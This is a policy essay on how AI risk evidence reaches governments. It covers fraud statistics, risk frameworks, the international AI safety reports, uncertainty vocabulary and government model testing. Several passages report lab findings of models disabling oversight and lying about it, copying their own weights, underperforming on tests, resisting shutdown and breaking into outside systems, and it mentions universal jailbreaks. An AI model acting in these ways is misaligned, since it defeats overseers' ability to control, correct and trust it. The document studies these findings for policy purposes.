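# How AI risk research reaches policymakers, and how much certainty policy should require

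## What counts as evidence of an AI risk, and what a policymaker must decide

Governments have to decide what to do about harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or might cause, and the evidence is very uneven. For some harms it includes victims' complaints and police statistics, while for others it consists of laboratory experiments, surveys of experts, and reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers and officials disagree about how strong the evidence should be before a government acts. Most of the dispute concerns general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce code, imitate voices and do much else, and especially frontier models, the most capable of these at a given time.

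### Cloned voices and loss of control

In voice-cloning fraud, a criminal uses an AI tool to generate speech in someone's voice from a recording, then rings a relative or colleague of that person to ask for money. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report cases of it in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Executives have authorised transfers of millions, and ordinary people have sent smaller sums to impostors posing as loved ones. In one study cited in the review, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

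The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the yearly tally of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints that referred to AI in some way, with losses totaling $893 million. Victims of "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a family member in trouble, claimed losses of over $5 million.

The harm certainly exists, but nobody knows its size, because these figures are poor measurements. A victim who never learns that the voice was synthetic does not mention AI in the complaint, and many victims are too embarrassed to complain at all. Investment scams with a reported link to AI cost $632 million, against more than $8 billion for all investment scams. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, but this is weak evidence, since the gap would be the same if most of the scammers had used no AI. The total does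 not show a trend either, because the category is new, according to KTVU's television news story *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

Loss of control refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No such event has happened, so the evidence consists of laboratory work and argument. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, while others think loss of control itself is implausible. Based on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in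 the relevant areas. The date matters because they also say the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

### Severity, likelihood and confidence

Safety engineers usually define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes this definition from an international standard and applies it to AI, along with a slightly richer scheme that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981. Their scheme defines a risk as a set of triplets ⟨*s*, *p*, *x*⟩, where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability, and *x* its consequences.

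Severity is *x* and likelihood is *p*. Confidence is separate from the triplet and describes how well supported the values assigned to *p* and *x* are. Risk scientists call this "strength of knowledge". According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator who cannot honestly say that a model has a 40% chance of producing inaccurate information should give a range, such as 25% to 50%, and then describe the knowledge behind it and how strong that knowledge is. Weak knowledge does not mean the evaluator did poor work, because even a careful assessment of a new technology may have little evidence to draw on.

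Voice-cloning fraud already happens, and the harm to each victim is moderate. Confidence in both of these claims is high, but confidence in estimates of the total harm is low. Loss of control could be extremely severe, but its likelihood is disputed and confidence is low.

Low confidence in a risk estimate does not make the risk unlikely, though people often treat it as if it did. Suppose two engineers each estimate the chance that a dam will fail within ten years, and both give 1% as their middle value. The first has records from hundreds of similar dams and would be surprised if the true figure fell outside 0.8% to 1.2%. The second is looking at a new design and finds 0.01%, 1% and 30% equally credible. The average of those three is a little over 10%, so the engineer who knows less should plan for a higher chance of failure. Other invented numbers would give a different result, and a poorly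 understood risk can turn out to be negligible.

A lack of evidence counts against a risk when someone has looked in the right place with a test that could have found it. Current tests for loss of control may not be able to detect it, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This makes a clean test result less reassuring.

Likelihood also depends on how the event is defined, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains how this can make the same AI system look safe or dangerous. If one chatbot conversation in a million leads to harm, the risk per conversation is tiny. But at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and if each had a single conversation, about 700 conversations would lead to harm weekly.

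Some researchers doubt that the scheme fits frontier AI at all. In established fields such as medicine, the possible harms are familiar and statistics exist on how often they occur. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts this with two worse situations. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. In the second, they cannot even list the events. If frontier AI is in the second situation, the set of triplets is incomplete and nobody can tell which ones are missing.

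### What each kind of evidence can show

*Incident records* document harms that have occurred. Examples include the complaints the FBI receives and the database of AI incidents maintained by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These records prove that a harm is real, but they are a poor measure of how often it occurs, because a rise in reports may come from more harm or from more reporting. They also don't cover harms that have never happened before.

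A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do, usually run before or soon after release. Success proves that the model has the ability under test conditions, but a model that fails may still have it. Another tester might have drawn out a better performance, and some models have scored below their usual level in experiments where a high score would have restricted their use. Success on a test also predicts real-world behaviour only loosely, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. In one study they describe, tuning models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions.

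In an *uplift study*, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless one related to it, with and without AI help. This is the most direct evidence on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. But the results may not apply to real attacks, because volunteers differ from terrorists, a safe task only resembles a dangerous one, and the model may be out of date before the results appear.

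How much AI adds to a risk also depends on the baseline. In one experiment, people shifted their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, and by 9 points after talking to another human. AI's persuasive effect was therefore 17 points compared with no conversation and 8 points compared with an ordinary human persuader. Similarly, according to the FBI, fraudsters who impersonated a company's executives or suppliers by email took about $3 billion in 2025, and victims linked $30 million of that to AI. The additional harm from AI within that $30 million is smaller if some of the frauds would have worked with a message written by a person.

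*Laboratory demonstrations* show that a model can behave in a particular way. Besides the experiment with the oversight mechanism, researchers have seen a model copy to a new server what they had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Such results are weak evidence about how often models would do this unprompted, because the researchers created the opportunity and sometimes supplied the motive.

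*Expert forecasts and ratings* provide estimates where no measurements exist. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants rated the severity of AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming no new AI-specific safeguards. Several noted that their ratings reflected uncertainty about how the question was framed more than a judgement about the risk. A reader who sees only the average cannot separate the two. Forecasts also summarize what experts already believe rather than add new observations, and experts who have read the same papers can share the same errors.

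*Theoretical argument* is the only kind of evidence that can come before any trace of the harm. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about control of machines decades before anyone could run an experiment on it. Such an argument is most useful when it breaks into parts that researchers can test. Loss of control, for instance, would require AI systems that have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and the opportunity to do so. Part of the second condition is that training can instil a goal the designers did not intend, which researchers have tested. They trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and went to the old location. This result supports that premise in a toy setting but does not test the rest of the argument.

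### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a choice between acting early on weak evidence, which may entrench poor measures, and waiting for strong evidence, which may come too late. The two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* call this the "evidence dilemma".

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) traced the dilemma of whether to act early or wait for more evidence to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress. Early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put more weight on the delay in evidence, because capabilities change fast and studies of their effects take time. They also describe the risks of acting early more sharply, including "entrenching ineffective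 interventions" and, elsewhere in the text, even harmful ones. Waiting, they write, can "leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts".

Rules written early can become outdated. Some governance schemes decide which models need extra safeguards by the amount of computing power used in training. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so a training threshold may miss models that need those safeguards. Waiting is also risky, because once a developer has published a model's weights for download, nobody can recall the copies.

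### From research to decision

Before evidence informs policy, someone produces it and someone else judges its quality. For example, the FBI logs complaints, or a laboratory plays cloned voices to listeners. Others then ask what a complaint that mentions AI actually records, or who the listeners were. Medicine has a standard procedure for judging quality, called GRADE, in which reviewers rate the certainty of evidence from high to very low. AI research has only the beginnings of such a procedure.

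The next step is evidence synthesis, which means weighing and summarising many studies, including conflicting ones, for decision-makers. A synthesis need not end in consensus, and a consensus may cover only part of the question. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio recorded broad agreement that the AI of the time could not cause loss of control, but views on loss of control in the following years ranged from implausible to likely. Advisers then turn findings into policy options and set out the costs of each. The international reports stop before this step and recommend no policies. Ministers, legislators or regulators make the decision, weighing budgets and rights as well as risks, and they answer to voters.

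Value judgements enter as early as the risk estimate. If an AI system might lead a user to self-harm but the probability is uncertain, an analyst can use the upper end of the range and knowingly overestimate the risk, or use the lower end and spare developers requirements they may not need. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* presents both as options for the same data. An official who receives a single number cannot tell which end the analyst used, and has in effect let the analyst choose how cautious the policy will be.

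### Light and heavy measures

Talk of "acting" or "waiting" also hides how many things a government can do. The table gives a rough order.

| Measure | What the government does | Main cost | How easily it can reverse course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research | Pays for tests, studies and incident databases | Public money | At the next budget |
| Disclosure | Requires developers to share test results, safety plans or incident reports | Staff time, some loss of secrecy | Easily, though published facts stay public |
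| Mandatory testing | Requires specified tests | Fees and delay | Fairly easily, unless outdated tests have become routine |
| Conditions on release | Allows release only with certain safeguards, or to certain users | Delay, lost sales, less useful products | With more difficulty, once firms have built around the rules |
| Prohibition | Forbids a kind of system or use | All the benefits of that system | It can lift the ban but cannot recover the lost years |

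Disclosure and testing requirements are process regulation, which governs how developers work. Conditions and prohibitions are substantive regulation, which limits what developers may build, release or do.

A measure is proportionate when the harm it prevents justifies its burden, given what is known. Judging this requires evidence about the measure as well as the risk. In one study, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the rate of correct identification from 10.7% to 21.6%. Most people still failed, but a modest effect can be enough to justify a measure as cheap as labelling, though probably not an expensive one.

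A decision is urgent when the harm from delay outweighs the value of what a government would learn by waiting. An urgent measure need not be burdensome. For example, an FBI team works with banks to freeze stolen money, and in 2025 it froze $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted thefts. The team has to act within hours or days, but its work doesn't restrict AI developers. Freezing the money helps whether or not the thief used a cloned voice, so poor data on AI's share of fraud is no reason to postpone it.

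Developers themselves have acted on low confidence. In 2025 several released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although the developers had not shown that the models would do so. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure if specified evidence appears.

Research on evaluation is probably the urgent, low-burden measure for loss of control. If models continue to get better at recognising tests, reliable measurement will become harder, and a government that waits for better evidence before funding better tests may end up with neither. A ban on developing more capable systems addresses the same worry but is far more burdensome. To justify one, its supporters need either a better-founded estimate of how likely loss of control is or an appeal to the precautionary principle,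 which in its various forms holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm.

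## How scientific assessments summarise AI risks for governments

Ministers cannot read the thousands of papers on AI published each year, so governments have asked groups of scientists to summarise them. Two such groups now work at the international level. The older one writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and the newer one, a United Nations panel, published its first report in July 2026. Both summarise evidence but have no mandate to recommend policy. How much officials can learn from their reports depends on who controls the text and what words such as "could" and "likely" mean in it.

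### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, agreed to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each timed for a later summit. Britain started the review and still supplies much of the staff. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the review.

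A team of over 30 people from universities, research institutes and think tanks wrote the 2026 edition. They sent early drafts to outside specialists, then a consolidated draft to a group of senior researchers and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international bodies. Civil society organisations also reviewed the consolidated draft, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers considered all the comments and adopted them "where appropriate", so no reviewer or government had a veto.

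By contrast, at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such reviews, governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that governments that have endorsed the summary are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations. The AI report gives its writers more freedom, but a government that dislikes one of its findings has made no commitment to accept it.

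The writers may use work that has not passed peer review, and they mark citations of work by AI companies with an asterisk. According to Bommasani, who belongs to the writing group, they choose sources for originality, impact, and how openly the researchers describe their methods, limitations and opposing views. These criteria leave a lot to judgement. Originality and impact are also weak evidence that a result is true, since a striking, widely cited preprint would do well on both even if it were wrong. The writers don't publish a quality rating for each study, so readers have to trust their selection or check the sources.

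For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered. They reasoned that a careful review helps most where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies would cover the rest. An official who reads only this report therefore gets no proper account of several harms that AI already causes.

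To make the report's account of the future more concrete, the OECD supplied four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, helped produce forecasts of capabilities. The executive summary is vaguer, calling it "plausible" that progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Planners can't use this to divide a budget between the three outcomes because it doesn't distinguish how likely each one is.

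Each section of the new edition lists what has changed, what makes the risk hard for policymakers, and what evidence is missing. The team also produced an extended summary for policymakers and, in October and November 2025, two short "Key Updates" on capabilities and safeguards.

The advisory panel's 2026 list of nominating countries and bodies includes every name from the 2025 list except the United States, without explanation. In the first edition, Bengio listed Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as a panel member. The most likely reason for the change is the new US administration that took office in January 2025. Bommasani contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris, who told the 2023 summit that the US wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", with her successor J.D. Vance, who told the 2025 summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. This evidence is circumstantial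 and doesn't show who decided what.

The US government, which has the most direct authority over many leading AI developers, has no nominee listed on the panel. This absence probably matters more politically than scientifically, because researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton still contribute and American companies still review drafts.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 candidates the Secretary-General had recommended. No more than two members may share a nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and no UN office reviews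 or approves their findings.

The resolution calls for an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it allows shorter briefs on particular themes. It excludes military AI, so for biological and chemical weapons the Panel considers misuse by criminals or terrorists but not military use.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, having first met only in March. The report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for which governments met in Geneva a few days later. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

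It is much broader in scope than the *International AI Safety Report*. It covers benefits as well as risks, across farming, schools, jobs, children's rights and languages. In one example, machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". This error could kill a patient, but a review of frontier risks would probably leave it out.

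It is not entirely clear how far the Panel's members agree. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, told reporters at the launch that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript. In the report's disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. An official cannot tell from the report whether all 40 scientists stand behind a particular sentence on loss of control, because it does not list dissents alongside individual findings.

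Agreement between the two international reports is only weak confirmation of a finding, because the reports share people and some of their evidence. Bengio leads both projects, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to one and members of the other. The Panel also cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its claims, including that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

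The Panel plans thematic briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment, and whether governance measures work. Its next annual report will go to the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### How climate science and medicine state certainty

IPCC authors use a common vocabulary, which Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues set out in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). This vocabulary separates confidence from likelihood.

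Authors rate confidence in a finding by placing it on a grid of evidence and agreement. Evidence may be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement may be low, medium or high. The authors then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when evidence is limited and agreement is low. The grid separates findings that nearly everyone accepts but few have studied from findings that many have studied and still dispute. An official might respond differently to the two, since more research is an obvious remedy for the first but may not settle the second.

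Each likelihood term has a fixed range.

| IPCC term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. An outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely", and the assessment uses the narrower term if the evidence supports it.

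Medical reviewers use the four-level GRADE system to rate their confidence in an estimated effect, such as the number of deaths a drug prevents. "High" means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means the true effect is probably close but could be substantially different. "Low" means their confidence is limited, and "very low" means the true effect is probably substantially different. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, conflicting results, too few participants, or a mismatch between what the researchers studied and what the decision-maker wants to know.

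Applying GRADE to AI research would often produce low ratings, but officials could see the reasons for them. An uplift study that assigns volunteers at random would start with a rating of high certainty. Reviewers might lower the rating one level because the study's safe task only resembles a dangerous one, and another because there were few volunteers, which would leave it at low.

### Biological risk and loss of control in the AI reports

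Both AI reports hedge their findings in ordinary English instead of rating them on a scale like these, and the hedges are less consistent than they look.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same decision about biological weapons in three ways. According to the executive summary, developers added safeguards after they "could not exclude the possibility" that their models could assist novices. According to the list of key developments, testing could not rule out that the models could "meaningfully help" novices. The introduction describes developers as "unable to confidently rule out" such assistance. The first wording would fit almost any capable model, because nobody can exclude a possibility altogether. The second requires a minimum amount of help and the third some degree of confidence, but neither specifies how much.

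The UN Panel writes that "AI is progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents. It attributes this to "studies" that it does not cite at that point, then adds that "the actual extent of this risk" is poorly understood. The first claim sounds like an established result, but the caveat leaves officials with little they can use. The passage comes from a list of subjects on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, and anyone who quotes the first claim alone will lose that context.

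A calibrated finding would specify who gets the help, with which task, compared with what, and how much difference it makes. With invented values, it might read: "Compared with internet access alone, the leading models of 2025 at least double the share of untrained people who complete a specified set of laboratory steps within three months (low confidence: limited evidence, low agreement)." Researchers could test that claim, and an official could see what would change it. Authors should add a likelihood term only if they have a basis for a probability. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, which surely include biological weapons, and should explain them carefully.

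Bengio and colleagues are unusually firm about loss of control: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". In the summary, they don't say how much this claim rests on test results and how much on the many mistakes that AI systems still make in long tasks. A claim based on test results needs a hedge, because models now recognise tests more often and could hide their abilities during them. The mistakes are better support, because a system that hides its abilities during tests would gain little by also failing at its users' ordinary work.

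Five months later, the UN Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people grant them more agency, which doesn't establish how large the risk was to begin with. The phrase could describe a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 or a rise from 1% to 10%, and a government should treat these very differently. The Panel also correctly warns that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, but this doesn't establish how often agents will disobey or how badly. The laboratory cases the Panel mentions, in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, are better evidence because they show a specific behaviour.

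Here the event needs a definition, such as an AI system that its developer tries and fails to shut down for a week. The finding also needs a deadline and separate statements for present and future systems. Again with invented values, it could read: "Exceptionally unlikely with systems released before 2026 (medium confidence). For systems released by 2030, experts' estimates range from below 1% to above 30%, and the authors could not agree on a narrower range." The second sentence is more useful than "could" because it shows an official how far apart the experts are.

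AI researchers studying loss of control lack the long series of measurements and physical models that climate scientists can draw on. Authors who refuse to give a probability because they think any percentage would be false precision can still define the event and state their confidence and the reasons for it.

### How readers misread verbal probabilities

A fixed vocabulary only helps if readers understand it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested readers' understanding by giving 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asking what probability each phrase conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could consult the IPCC's conversion table, and others saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

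Readers took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Their interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. Printing the probability range in the sentence brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson repeated the exercise with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants again read the terms as closer to 50% than intended, and numerical ranges again reduced the gap. The participants were members of the public, so officials who read such reports for a living may do better, but ministers and legislators are often closer in expertise to the public than to the reports' authors.

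Readers tend to interpret probability terms as closer to 50% than experts intend, which is especially a problem for severe risks. If experts call a catastrophe "very unlikely" and mean 2%, a reader who takes this to mean 25% will think the case for drastic measures is much stronger than it is. Readers make the opposite mistake with nearly certain harms, which they take to be about as likely as not. The AI reports have a more basic problem, because they give "could", "may" and "plausible" no official meaning. Readers can take "could" to mean 40% or 1% with equal justification.

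### Synthesis and consensus

Bommasani argues that once evidence has been synthesised, the scientific community should work towards general agreement about what it shows. He considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best synthesis available and thinks it should keep to synthesis, which already occupies more than a hundred people for many months. He sees a "complete void" in efforts to build consensus and wants it filled by NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

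He suggests a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The topics would be narrow and technical. For instance, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to run evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not settled which evaluations do. They also disagree about thresholds based on the computing power used in training.

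Bommasani defends a role for scientific conferences in policy against researchers who would object to it, arguing that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy and that peer review already shapes what the field accepts. He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people who disagree about AI's dangers can still agree on better ways to measure them. This reply is convincing for evaluations but much less so for the probability of loss of control, because that dispute is largely about future systems, which nobody can measure yet.

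Industry influence is a bigger problem than Bommasani acknowledges. AI companies employ many of the people who attend NeurIPS and provide much of its funding. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for paper reviews could manage this influence. Those rules let a reviewer step aside from one paper by a colleague, but almost every industry researcher has an interest in which tests regulators adopt. If they all stepped aside, the conference would lose much of the expertise that makes it attractive.

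*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out a research agenda agreed at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The conference brought together researchers from companies, universities and government institutes in several countries, including the US and China. The agenda covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. It suggests that scientists can already agree on what to study, but it leaves open how large any of the risks is.

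### Rare outcomes and old evidence

Consensus also has a drawback, which Bommasani acknowledges. Groups agree most easily on expected outcomes with numbers attached, so they can end up playing down extreme ones. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made this criticism of the IPCC in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). In its report of that year, the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The report explained that this range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the published literature offered no basis for a figure. But a planner who copied the range into a flood-defence scheme would have omitted a process that could make the rise much larger.

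Ressa described a similar process at the UN. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, they "build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She concluded that readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She is right that negotiation can remove alarming claims, but it can also remove reassuring ones, such as that loss of control is implausible. The text therefore gives no firm lower limit on how worried a well-informed scientist should be. Printing the range of members' views would solve more of this problem than making the central message more or less alarming. The IPCC partly solves it by letting its authors describe alternative interpretations and attach comments that record dissent.

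The assessments also go out of date quickly. Bengio and his team finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it was published the following month, OpenAI announced results for its model o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had thought was out of reach. He added a note reminding readers that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The UN Panel worked faster. Its report, published on 1 July 2026, included figures through May, but Ressa said that May "already feels like a while ago".

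Updates and thematic briefs can shorten the delay, though they give reviewers less time to find mistakes. Readers can also partly correct for the delay themselves. AI capabilities have mostly increased, so an old report probably understates what the best systems can do. Evidence about actual harm is harder to adjust, because a new study may show that a feared effect is small. Findings about methods tend to last longer. For example, the warning that test results predict real-world behaviour poorly still applies when a new model comes out.

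### The refusal to recommend

At the UN launch, several reporters asked what governments should do. One asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Another said that the IPCC had spent its early years explaining the science, and that "it didn't work".

Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and weaken its ability to provide evidence. He said that facts get distorted when they are mixed with preferences, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Both said that policy was a matter for member states, which would take it up at the Global Dialogue. But the Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything, so an official who needs to choose a measure gets evidence from the Panel and discussion from the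 Dialogue.

The separation is also less complete than Bengio suggested. The Panel's members write that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that target and amplify it, and elsewhere that companies need legal incentives to develop safer products. These are effectively recommendations, but they omit the costs and alternatives that a proper policy analysis would include.

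Scientists could help officials more, without prescribing policy, by reporting what each measure achieves, for example "if a government requires this test, it will catch roughly this share of dangerous models, at this cost". The choice would still depend on how much the government cares about the harm and the expense. The IPCC already has a working group that assesses ways to limit climate change, even though it is barred from prescribing them. The UN Panel has started by counting over 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes. It found that hardly anyone measures whether they work in practice, so even a panel that was allowed to recommend one would have little evidence for its choice.

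## How the results of model tests reach officials, and what is lost on the way

The international assessments draw on model tests that other people ran months earlier. Officials also hear about such tests more directly, from government institutes, AI developers and independent evaluators. These sources differ in how closely they can examine a model, what they are free to publish, and whether anyone has to act on their results. People also shorten results as they pass them on, and a briefing can easily report a number without the conditions it depends on.

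### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that Anthropic had not shared its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

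In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue, but said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The institute can publish its own findings, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests without making policy recommendations. The institute's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement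 and adds that every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass. If a minister repeats only the 40-fold figure, listeners may think the safeguards hold, even though a skilled attacker could still get past them in several hours.

No law obliges developers to act on the institute's findings or ministers to answer them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, says in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government's October plans would not change this.

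The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, developers sometimes supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see abilities ordinary customers could not reach.

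But companies can withdraw from these agreements at any time, and CAISI cannot delay or block a release, as The Next Web reported. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that the administration lacks the authority to require testing and propose a voluntary scheme instead. In June 2026, the president signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme. Both institutes therefore depend on the goodwill of the companies they test, which gives them a reason to be tactful in public, whether or not they act on it.

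### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine providers that refuse.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel has no automatic access to models, though it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. Confidentiality rules cover much of what its members learn, so the public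 may not hear about a warning sent to the Commission.

Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but does not have to. A provider must respond to a formal demand from the Commission, but the panel cannot make one itself. An alert still makes inaction harder to defend, because officials cannot later claim they were not told.

### Developers, outside evaluators and legislatures

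Developers know most about their models because they can test unfinished versions and watch what happens when their own staff use them. When they release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. They choose most of the tests and decide how much detail to include. Since January 2026, California has required large developers that release a new frontier model to publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, but no official has to reply to it.

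Outside evaluators can check some of this, but on terms the developer sets. METR, a Berkeley non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal teams the right to review and approve the text before publication. METR (2026) says that both sides understood the review as a check for trade secrets, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

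Legislatures get most test results second-hand, through hearings, letters and briefings. By convention, the British government answers a select committee's report within about two months, but no such convention covers test results. Campaigners also bring evidence to legislators. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq also notes that Anthropic's models appear to have reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner. That detail matters to legislators because a misconfigured test calls for a different remedy than a model that breaks out of a secure one.

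### METR's time horizon

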